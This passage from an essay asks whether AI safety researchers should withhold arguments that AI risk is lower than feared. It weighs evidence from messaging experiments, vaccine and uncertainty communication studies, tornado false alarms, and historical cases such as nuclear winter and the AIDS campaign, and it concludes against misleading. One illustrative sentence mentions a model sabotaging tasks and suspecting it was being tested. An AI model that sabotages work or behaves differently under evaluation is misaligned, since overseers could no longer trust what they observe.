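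In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correcting for the number of tests. The drop didn't appear in the larger third experiment. The critics' prediction was plausible but mostly failed. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading headlines. The critics also worry about how politicians divide their time and how funders divide their money, which is harder to test.

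AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher survey of about 570 Americans that is more directly relevant to discouraging arguments. The survey asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each respondent one of eleven short arguments (including a control), and then asked again. In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though many of them called the argument fairly compelling.

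This confused the organisers until they realised that they had listed counterarguments under each argument. Once they removed these, people became slightly more likely to raise their estimates, with an average increase of 1.3%. A reader of AI Impacts' blog found it embarrassing that including counterarguments could reverse the result, and suggested following each one with a reply. So brief, unanswered counterarguments do seem to make the public think AI is less dangerous, though the way people entered their answers (in a text box, on a slider or with buttons) also affected how far their estimates moved. The results don't show whether people would also do less about the danger.

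For much of the public, existential risk may not be the main reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and a ranking can't show whether the winning messages would make anyone sign a petition. But the consultancy Engagious got similar results from focus groups the next summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, and reaching catastrophe last.

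If this is right, a voter who wants AI rules to protect their children has little reason to change their mind when they hear that extinction is less likely than researchers thought, while a donor who gives to AI safety only to prevent extinction has much more reason to.

Many members of the public have also thought of the reassuring arguments already. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement. Of the people who disagreed and gave reasons, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said that AI would be under human control. Many others thought that different threats were more urgent. Safety researchers can't keep these arguments from people who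 thought of them on their own, although hearing an expert agree might make those people more confident.

Politicians hear some discouraging arguments from AI companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that some experts wanted a pause, about which he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper concludes that believing AI development was inevitable led him to set aside any attempt to slow it down. The transcripts can't prove this, since he may have had other reasons. But if defeatism did influence him, safety researchers could have helped more by answering the argument than by avoiding the subject.

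### Researchers and funders

The experiments tested brief messages, mostly on members of the public. Defenders of withholding worry more about students choosing careers, researchers deciding whether to stay in the field, and foundations planning their next five years of grants. These people hear arguments repeatedly, discuss them with friends, and may depend on the field for their income. The effect of one message might fade within a week, or repeated messages might gradually change someone's plans.

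Studies of more relevant audiences are small and still measure only opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, on how various safety arguments affected their views, but not on whether they changed jobs. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. A whole talk is a better test than five headlines, but the audience had chosen to attend, no comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares was the speaker.

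Conservation biologists have the same gap in their evidence. They have argued for years about whether their field needs more hope, yet Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) note that few people have studied whether hope helps conservation workers persist.

Safety researchers may also react differently from the public. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to think about mortal danger and remain effective. If so, gloomy arguments might discourage them less than they would other people. Reassuring arguments might discourage them more, since many of them chose the work because of careful estimates of the risk and could leave it for the same reason, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did.

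A large training programme could learn more by sending a random half of its applicants a good essay arguing that the risk is low, then checking two years later how many people in each half were doing safety work. It would also need to ask those who had left what they were doing instead, because some might have found something more useful.

The evidence about people in the field is mostly anecdotal. On April Fools' Day in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay, usually known as "Death with Dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and should at least try to die with more dignity. Some readers called it demoralising, but one said it had made them start working on alignment. Nobody knows which reaction was more common, and anyone who had given up on the subject would have been unlikely to comment.

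## How candour and exaggeration affect trust

A researcher who briefs a senator this year will probably want the senator to listen again next year. Even if sharing a discouraging argument loses some support now, it may make later warnings more believable. The best evidence on this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health officials had to recommend new vaccines and feared that talking about side effects would make people less willing to get vaccinated.

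### The trade-off over vaccines

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Participants read about a hypothetical vaccine. Some read clear facts in its favour, and others read clear facts against it, for example that it was less effective than a flu vaccine. A third group read a vague, reassuring description that called the side effects "acceptable".

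People who read the unfavourable facts were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, but it did lower trust and make them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that doubts based on clear facts are "reason-based", so officials can still discuss them with people. He expected the extra trust to help in the next health crisis, although the experiments didn't follow anyone that long.

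A donor who hears that a researcher's risk estimate has fallen from 20% to 10% may likewise give less this year and trust the researcher more. If the donor asks about the estimate and the researcher replies only that the danger is "still very serious", the donor is more like the people who read the vague message. But a donor who doesn't know that a new argument exists has no vagueness to notice. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against evasive answers than against silence.

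Whether candour is worth losing some support now depends on how often the researcher will need people's trust later. Suppose 50 out of 100 legislators would vote for a safety bill after a one-sided briefing, but only 45 after a candid one. Suppose also that 53 would heed each later warning from a group that had been candid, compared with 50 if it had not. The candid group loses five votes now and gains three listeners for each later warning. If each warning matters as much as the bill, the group has gained more than it lost after two warnings. If the bill is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, the group should give the one-sided briefing, at least on these invented numbers. Campaigners often think their current bill is the last chance, so people with short timelines should be wary of the temptation to withhold arguments for this reason.

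Other studies have found less harm from candour. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* found in two online experiments that detailed information about a vaccine's benefits and risks barely changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. For *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. Some read a message, adapted from the National Health Service website, that simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Others read a balanced version that gave figures for side effects and described what was still unknown. The two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated and had about the same trust in the information, but people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more.

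Kerr and colleagues' second experiment, about a new nuclear power plant, gives defenders of withholding much better evidence. People who read the persuasive message rated it less trustworthy than others rated the balanced one, yet they supported nuclear power more strongly. A campaigner who wants votes next week could reasonably choose the persuasive message, even though readers will trust it less.

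### Raising an objection and answering it

A two-sided message states the points against its conclusion as well as those for it. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) pooled the results of many studies comparing such messages with one-sided ones. Both found that two-sided messages were more persuasive if they answered the opposing points. Messages that mentioned those points without answering them tended to be less persuasive than one-sided messages, though O'Keefe didn't find this disadvantage in advertising. The differences were small on average.

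In the earlier sabotage example, a two-sided briefing would tell the legislator that a new training method had cut sabotage from 6% to 0.2% of tasks, and might then explain that the model often suspected it was being tested. The meta-analyses suggest that the briefing would be more persuasive than the 6% figure alone if it included this explanation, and less persuasive if it didn't. Similarly, people in AI Impacts' survey became less worried about AI after reading unanswered counterarguments.

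Candour does a campaigner little harm when there is a good reply. A researcher who has spent a month looking for a flaw in a discouraging argument, and failed to find one, has no reply to the argument itself. They can still answer the conclusion that some listeners will draw from it, by explaining why a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify a lot of safety work. But they shouldn't mention only the objections they can defeat, because that would make a briefing look candid while hiding the strongest reasons for doubt.

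### Saying how uncertain an estimate is

Many scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average change in trust compared with seeing only the figure, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

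| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A numerical range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague warning reduced it somewhat. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website. One version of an article gave unemployment as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no detectable effect on the 1,531 participants' trust in either the number or the statisticians.

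Later studies mostly support this. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries, and in a British experiment that included predictions of COVID-19 deaths. Such predictions are closer to forecasts of AI catastrophe than unemployment figures are. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

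A researcher could therefore probably tell a senator "about 10%, though it could be anywhere from 3% to 25%" without losing much trust. But several features of AI catastrophe forecasts make admitting uncertainty more damaging. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns reviewed earlier research in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* and noted that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. AI experts disagree a great deal. The evidence is also weak, and the trials in *The effects of quality of evidence communication* suggest that saying so reduces trust. People told that the quality of the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was low trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people told it was high.

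Climate scientists have a similar problem when they can't put limits on an uncertainty. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) found in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* that people trusted scientists more when a forecast of sea level rise included a best and a worst case, such as one foot and four feet. Trust fell when the scientists also admitted that storms could make the effects worse in ways they couldn't fully predict. An honest AI forecaster has to admit the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody can reliably set limits on what future systems will do.

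Stressing a doubt can also mislead. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped saying that there is no link between vaccines and autism. Its website began saying that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism, Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* reports. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the health authority less.

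The researchers said this was not an argument against openness, because the new wording exaggerated doubt about a question on which scientists broadly agree. They recommended giving uncertainty as much weight as the evidence as a whole supports. A researcher who publishes a discouraging argument should do the same. If the argument is only a conjecture, presenting it to a senator as equal to the rest of the evidence would be misleading, even if every sentence were true.

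### When an estimate changes

Saying how uncertain an estimate is may help trust most when the estimate later turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a vaccine. For half of them, the official confirmed that it was 60% effective. For the others, the official gave a range of 50% to 70% and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. Then they all read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%, which was below even the range. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement.

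Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,165 people in Britain, in which the later figure was at the worst end of the original range. After seeing that figure, people who had first been given a range for the vaccine's effectiveness stayed more willing to take it than people who had been given a single figure. The difference was similar for safety, but not quite statistically significant. In both cases, giving a range at the start had not made people less willing to be vaccinated.

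In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation, and the evidence then changed. Charlotte Dries said in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that people trusted the authority more if it had explained its uncertainty at the start. But she thought communicators should aim to be trustworthy rather than to be trusted. They can choose to be open about uncertainty but can't make the audience trust them for it.

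These results suggest that a researcher who told a senator last year that the risk was "20%, but perhaps as low as 5%" can now say 10% without losing much trust. A researcher who simply said 20% will find it harder to revise the estimate without losing trust, and may be tempted to keep quiet. However, in all three experiments the later news was that a vaccine was worse than people had first heard. An AI researcher who lowers a risk estimate brings good news, and people might forgive excessive caution more easily. They might also suspect that the researcher had been exaggerating all along.

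### Hyde's transparency paradox

The philosopher Byron Hyde thinks scientists can lose trust by being honest. In *Lying increases trust in science*, Hyde discusses a "transparency paradox", in which openness seems both to build trust in science and to destroy it. According to Bangor University's *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*, Hyde's explanation is that openness about good news increases trust, while openness about bad news, such as conflicts of interest, reduces it. Hyde attributes this to people's idealised picture of science, which honest accounts of its failures contradict.

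If trust were all that mattered, scientists should report good news and lie when there was none. Hyde finds this conclusion troubling and wants to correct the public's idealised picture of science through education. Stephen John also began from this false picture, but he was more willing to let scientists work around it. Education is the better remedy, but it will be too slow for a researcher who has to brief a committee next month.

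Hyde's explanation seems to conflict with Petersen and colleagues' results, since bad news about a vaccine increased trust in the authorities. One possible reason is that side effects reflect badly on the vaccine, whereas a conflict of interest reflects badly on the scientists. On this reading, an argument that AI risk is lower than people thought could be good news about AI but bad news about the researchers who gave the higher figure. Safety organisations that presented their early estimates as firm have the most to fear from an honest correction. They could avoid much of the embarrassment of later corrections by describing future estimates as rough from the start.

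### False alarms

Researchers who exaggerate the danger may also lose trust, because people may stop listening if the disasters they are warned about keep failing to happen. Tornado warnings offer a way to test this.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. The paper controls for other influences on casualties and finds that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

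This evidence is stronger than that from most of the vaccine experiments because it concerns deaths rather than answers to a questionnaire. But Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) later surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. They found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter, and that residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

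Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more tornadoes. Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, and he saw merit in this despite the risks. The same approach is harder to recommend for human extinction, because nobody could learn from a missed warning, whereas a town that gets no warning of one tornado can be better prepared for the next.

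Tornado warnings also differ from extinction warnings because people find out within an hour whether a tornado came. If someone says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone this century, another quiet year hardly shows that they were wrong. Even if the century ends safely, the forecast may have been reasonable, since nothing happens after nine in ten of an accurate forecaster's 10% warnings. But few people will remember the 10% if the headline they read was that AI was going to kill them.

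More specific predictions about AI are much more like tornado warnings. If safety groups say every year that the newest model could let amateurs cause a pandemic, and it never happens, legislators will have their own record of false alarms. Some of those warnings may have been sensible, and some may have prevented the harm by prompting companies to add safeguards, but legislators can't easily tell which. The tornado evidence therefore gives researchers a reason to attach a probability and a date to such warnings, and to say publicly when one proves too pessimistic.

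### Masks and herd immunity

Health officials made two decisions early in the pandemic that people often cite as proof that managing the public destroys trust.

The first concerned masks. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying them. He wrote that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus, and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. On 8 March, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there was no reason for people to walk around with a mask. He too mentioned that hospitals might run short. On 3 April, the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings.

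In June 2020 Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet that public health experts had been concerned because surgical masks and the more protective N95 masks were in very short supply. Critics took this as an admission that officials had lied about whether masks worked to save them for hospitals. The record is less clear. Adams and Fauci had both mentioned the shortage at the time, so it wasn't a secret motive, but they had also discouraged people from thinking that masks would help them, which made the shortage look like a secondary reason.

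The officials have a reasonable defence. In early March they didn't know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and had little evidence that cloth masks would help. Nurses were treating infected patients every day and needed the masks much more than shoppers did. If officials had said "Masks may protect you, but please leave them for nurses", some people would have rushed out to buy them. But the public would have known the real reason for the request, and officials would have had less to explain in April.

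The second decision is closer to withholding a discouraging argument. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that a virus can no longer spread widely. Early in the pandemic, Fauci usually said this would take 60% to 70% of the population, but by December 2020 he was saying as much as 85%. He told Donald McNeil of the New York Times that he had said 70% to 75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed that 60% or more would take it, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He added that nobody really knew the true figure, but that it was probably between 70% and 90%.

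McNeil reported that new science had also influenced Fauci's figures. Fauci could say in his defence that all the numbers he mentioned in this account were within the range he considered plausible. He may also have been right that a target of 90% would have made people give up on vaccination. A few days later he stressed on CNN that the figures were only estimates. But people who heard the figures assumed that they reflected what Fauci knew about the virus, and could not tell that polls had influenced them. He could have said "somewhere between 70% and 90%" from the start, and the experiments on numerical ranges suggest that this would have reduced trust in him only slightly.

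It is much harder to show that either decision damaged trust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Confidence fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats. School closures, vaccine mandates and a bitter election happened in the same period, and a poll can't separate their effects from those of Fauci's two statements.

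Asking people directly gives only limited evidence of how candour affects trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt key information had been missing. But people often don't know what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusted the government would be quick to blame its messages. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* similarly concludes that officials didn't always explain candidly why their advice had changed, and that people sometimes found it untruthful. These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how much trust officials would have kept by being franker.

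### What this means for the three positions

Defenders of withholding can cite the nuclear power experiment, in which the less trusted message won more support, and the fall in vaccine acceptance that Petersen and colleagues found. The research on unanswered objections and on low-quality evidence also supports their case, as does Hyde's argument if the discouraging news embarrasses the field. These findings support withholding most strongly when one decision matters far more than any later one and nobody is likely to discover the omission.

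Supporters of open debate can cite the rest of Petersen and colleagues' results and the experiments in which early candour made a later correction less damaging. The tornado deaths are evidence against exaggeration, but weaker evidence against silence, because a researcher can withhold an argument without issuing a false alarm.

The evidence best supports the view that researchers may choose what to emphasise but may not mislead. Giving uncertainty as a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, and answering an objection makes a message more persuasive. The CDC's new wording did harm because it gave a doubt more weight than it deserved.

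## Advocacy communities that distorted their own beliefs

The experiments on trust measured what outsiders think of people who withhold information. But a group that withholds inconvenient arguments may also forget them, which would lead it to make worse decisions even if outsiders still trusted it. The evidence for this comes from history, because nobody can run a ten-year experiment on a movement. In each of four well-known cases, critics accused well-meaning people of playing down something true for fear of how others would react. The accused had a defence every time, and in the first case the accuser made mistakes too.

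### Vegan nutrition

Many effective altruists give up animal products because of how farms treat animals. In 2022 the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand was working in an office for people concerned with existential risk, and found that many of the vegans there had not thought about how to replace what they no longer ate. Vegan food has few natural sources of vitamin B12 and not much iron or vitamin D. Some of the vegans complained of tiredness or poor concentration, so she got a small grant to test them.

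Her *Vegan Nutrition Testing Project* (2023) reported that three of the four vegans and near-vegans who took a urine test had severe iron deficiencies. The fourth ate a lot of iron and had a parent with a genetic tendency to absorb too much of it. Nobody lacked B12, probably because they all took supplements. In a second round, described in *Lessons learned from offering in-office nutritional testing*, 20 people had blood tests, with priority for those who were tired. Only 13 sent in their results, and the laboratory forgot to measure many people's ferritin, the best indicator of stored iron. Even if everyone with a missing result was healthy, 10% of the 20 were anaemic and 25% had ferritin that Van Nostrand considered low.

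The second group included people who ate meat, and neither round had a proper comparison group. Van Nostrand said the results couldn't show whether veganism was to blame. She still suspected it was, but told readers not to change their minds based on her tests.

Later in 2023 she published an essay accusing vegan advocates within effective altruism of spreading falsehoods and making it hard to ask questions. She thought most of them meant well and feared that talk of health problems would lead people to eat more animals. She wrote that a few had said outright that people shouldn't share true information if it had bad results. More often, commenters attacked claims she had never made, hinted at disagreements they wouldn't state, or cited weak studies and stopped replying when she checked them. In one exchange, it took more than 13 comments for her to conclude that the other person disputed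 hardly any of her facts.

Each of these is an ordinary annoyance of arguing online, but Van Nostrand argued that together they discouraged people from discussing the subject. She recalled that after a year or two, people stopped raising it on the movement's Facebook pages and complained to each other in private. New members then heard the moral case for veganism and nothing about iron. She also remembered a charity evaluator that kept recommending leafleting for years after critics had challenged its figures, and disowned the figures only after a hostile article appeared. She was relying on memory for this example because she couldn't find the original correction.

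Van Nostrand's first example was a commenter, Martín Soto. She wrote that Soto thought careless veganism was a made-up problem, wanted to suppress public discussion of it, and cared less about the people it harmed than about the animals they would otherwise eat. Soto denied all three. He had accepted that some people in the community became vegan carelessly. His main worry, which her summary left out, was that readers would take her posts as permission to think less about ethics. He was happy for her to test small groups and wanted health advice for anyone on an unusual diet, but he objected to drawing and broadcasting shaky conclusions from a few tests. He also said her complaint applied to her own posts, because she could count the people who had started taking supplements but not those who had begun to take animals less seriously.

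Soto asked Van Nostrand to change her framing and to leave more of the subject to private conversation. "Suppression" is too strong a word for this, because he threatened nobody and proposed no ban. One reader pointed out that they would never have heard of the test results if Van Nostrand had shared them only in private.

Another reader later checked parts of the essay against the comments it quoted and found several of them misdescribed. Van Nostrand had claimed that Soto thought the problem was made up. The reader concluded that this was clearly false and that her own quotations were enough to show it. A doctor whom Van Nostrand had criticised at length listed half a dozen such errors. Van Nostrand had written that the doctor excused vegan advocacy because it was no worse than fast-food advertising, when the doctor had been describing an imaginary worst case. The essay also implied that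 Natalia Mendonca had likened a diet study to a randomised trial, and Mendonca objected that she never had. Van Nostrand added links to some of these objections but stood by her summary of Soto, which some readers thought was fair.

The tests show that some people in one office were short of iron without knowing it, but they don't show that anyone's silence was the cause. Soto's experience was also the opposite of Van Nostrand's, since every vegan he had met stressed B12 supplements. Van Nostrand's essay describes a plausible way for a community to stop discussing a subject without anyone banning it. It also shows how hard it is to describe a group's evasions fairly after years of arguing with it.

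### Nuclear winter

By the early 1980s the chemist Paul Crutzen, who later wrote the disputed essay on geoengineering, had been collecting smoke from burning forests in Brazil. According to the American Institute of Physics, he then looked at a 1975 report on the effects of nuclear war and worried that it concentrated on dust and neglected smoke. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks calculated that the smoke from a nuclear war could make noon as dark as twilight. Five other scientists, including the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, put the smoke into a simple computer model of the atmosphere and concluded that a large war would bring months of darkness and freezing cold, which they called nuclear winter.

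Sagan announced this on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size and raised the possibility of human extinction.

Brian Martin, a social scientist who studied the controversy in 1988, thought that the *Science* paper and a companion paper on biology leaned towards the worst case in several ways. The model had one dimension, height, so it left out the moderating effect of the oceans. The text mentioned this, but the tables and abstract highlighted the extreme results for land. One scenario used only 100 megatons, a small part of the superpowers' arsenals, and many readers concluded that any small nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. But the scenario assumed 1,000 bombs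 and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size. The biologists raised extinction in their summary and conclusion without discussing it in between. They didn't mention that rich countries could eat the grain they feed to animals, or ask what would happen in a place like Tasmania, which has hydroelectric power and many sheep.

A careful reader could have found most of this in the papers. The biologists also explained their choice, saying that decision-makers should know what the most dangerous scenarios could lead to. Their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Martin thought the two sides disagreed mainly about who had to prove what, and he pointed out that critics chose their evidence selectively too.

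More detailed models soon gave smaller effects. Stephen Schneider, who would describe the double ethical bind three years later, and Starley Thompson wrote in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) that the global apocalypse now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They preferred the term "nuclear autumn", but didn't accept that they had refuted the basic theory. In 1990 the original five scientists estimated that a full-scale summer war would cool the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20°C, and conceded that they had overestimated the cooling at first. Schneider said the two sides' numbers had more or less converged.

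People now remember the episode partly for a story that several eminent physicists thought the 1983 study was bad but kept quiet because they didn't want to seem to favour nuclear war. Freeman Dyson called the study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" and despaired of correcting the public record. Victor Weisskopf said that the science was terrible but that perhaps the psychology was good. Richard Feynman didn't think its authors knew what they were talking about.

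The source for these quotations is Russell Seitz, who published them in 1986 and reprinted them on his blog in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Seitz favoured American military strength and thought the peace movement had turned a conjecture into advertising. He described Dyson's criticism as private and didn't say who had heard it. Other works, including *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, have taken quotations from Seitz, so a remark that appears in several places may still depend on one person's account.

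Dyson's part of the story has better support. In his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, he wrote that as a scientist he wanted to rip the theory apart, but as a human being he wanted to believe it. However, in his *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan thanked Dyson and others for discussing the work or reviewing a draft, so Dyson may have told Sagan what he thought and kept it only from the public.

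Other critics did speak up. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) warned that many people were treating an uncertain prediction as fact. The editor of *Nature* published cautionary comments, and in January 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in that journal that the research had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Richard Turco, the lead author of the 1983 paper, dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant "dabbling in atmospheric physics". Martin found this at least partly wrong, since Seitz then had a Harvard appointment and had published peer-reviewed research. That exchange might well have discouraged other physicists from joining the debate.

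Seitz also accused Sagan of selective disclosure, or publishing only the evidence that favours one conclusion. He reported that Sagan sent questionnaires to nearly 100 people who had attended a closed meeting about the theory in April 1983, and published about two dozen of his favourite replies. If this is right, readers could not know how many of the others had doubts.

Research on nuclear winter largely died down after the Cold War (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024) and revived in the 2000s because of concern about India and Pakistan. Using much better models, climate scientists calculated that a war with only 50 nuclear weapons could cool the planet by about 1.25°C, according to Stanford University's *Q&A with Paul N. Edwards*. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. But a team at Los Alamos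 calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than such studies assume. Scientists were still divided after a National Academies report in June 2025, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*.

The early critics were therefore right that the first figures were too high, but people who dismissed the danger in 1986 were too hasty. Johns Hopkins APL notes that government interest has remained low. The exaggeration of the 1980s may have contributed to this, though governments with nuclear weapons had other reasons to ignore the subject.

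### Adaptation to climate change

Adapting to climate change includes building sea walls, breeding crops that survive drought and moving people off flood plains. In 2007 Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz argued in *Nature* that people concerned about the climate had long treated adaptation as taboo. Campaigners feared that governments would stop trying to cut emissions if they thought they could adapt, and that talking about adaptation would sound like giving up. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness".

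Campaigners could keep this taboo without hiding any facts, by leaving a topic off the agenda, along with the discouraging thought that even large cuts in emissions would take decades to make much difference to the weather. Pielke and colleagues gave the example of Manila, where officials had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year. Meanwhile, people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year or more. Officials who attribute floods only to carbon emissions can overlook a bigger cause that they could address themselves.

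Calling adaptation "taboo" was a slight exaggeration, since the 1992 UN climate treaty mentions it and the IPCC was assessing it in the 1990s. The campaigners also had some reason to fear that discussing adaptation would weaken efforts to cut emissions, because some governments would have welcomed an excuse to delay. But they were guessing, and researchers who later tested a similar fear about geoengineering found little sign of the effect in the public. Gore told *The Economist* in 2008 that he had changed his mind about adaptation because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made adaptation one of its goals. Nobody can say how much flood damage earlier spending on adaptation would have prevented.

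### A campaign that told everyone they were at risk

In 1987 AIDS was killing mainly gay men and people who injected drugs in the United States, and many voters had little sympathy for either group. That October the CDC launched a national campaign, America Responds to AIDS, which stressed that anyone could catch the disease.

In a May 1996 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe called the campaign's message technically true but highly misleading. They wrote that for most heterosexuals, the risk from a single act of sex was smaller than the risk of ever being struck by lightning. Officials had feared that the public wouldn't care enough about a disease it associated with gay men and drug users. One CDC official told the reporters he saw little harm in exaggerating the risk slightly, since it might persuade someone to use a condom.

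Bennett and Sharpe also found that the federal prevention budget set aside nothing specifically for gay and bisexual men, although gay men and drug users made up 83% of reported cases. Much of the budget paid for programmes aimed at people at fairly low risk, such as college students.

The campaign has a strong defence. In 1987 nobody knew how far the virus would spread among American heterosexuals, and in parts of Africa it was already passing mainly between men and women. In 1988 the government posted a leaflet to households across the country, telling readers that their risk depended on what they did, not who they were. This was true and may have spared gay men some hostility. Heterosexuals who felt at risk also had a reason to support spending on research that would help everyone. Congress deserves much of the blame for the neglect of gay men, because the Senate voted overwhelmingly,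 in the month the campaign began, to stop the CDC from funding material that encouraged homosexual activity, and a franker campaign would have met the same opposition.

As with Anthony Fauci's figures for herd immunity, officials could defend each statement, but the audience couldn't tell that political worries had shaped the message. A student at almost no risk could become very frightened without hearing anything false. The CDC officials didn't deceive themselves, since they had the case counts, but a teacher or local councillor planning a prevention programme was more likely to have only the slogan.

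### How a group comes to believe its own message

A group can end up believing the version it prepared for the public even if nobody in it ever lies. The simplest cause is turnover. Suppose all 100 members of a movement know a serious objection to its main claim but never mention it in public. Each year 20 people leave at random, and 20 newcomers who have heard only the public version replace them. After five years, about 33 of the people who knew the objection are left, and after ten years, about 11. By then most members aren't withholding the objection, because they have never heard it. One person who commented on Van Nostrand's work had spent a year in a college vegan club without hearing anyone mention supplements. The other members may not have known about the issue themselves.

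But people who doubt the cause are more likely to leave, which changes the group's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 members of a safety group put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 50 put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. If half of the less worried members leave, the average rises to 23%, and if all of them leave, it rises to 30%. A newcomer who asks around will then take 30% as the considered view of everyone who has studied the question. Doubters who stay but stop talking have the same effect on the newcomer. Van Nostrand herself avoided the subject in public for years because discussing it looked like a lot of work for no benefit.

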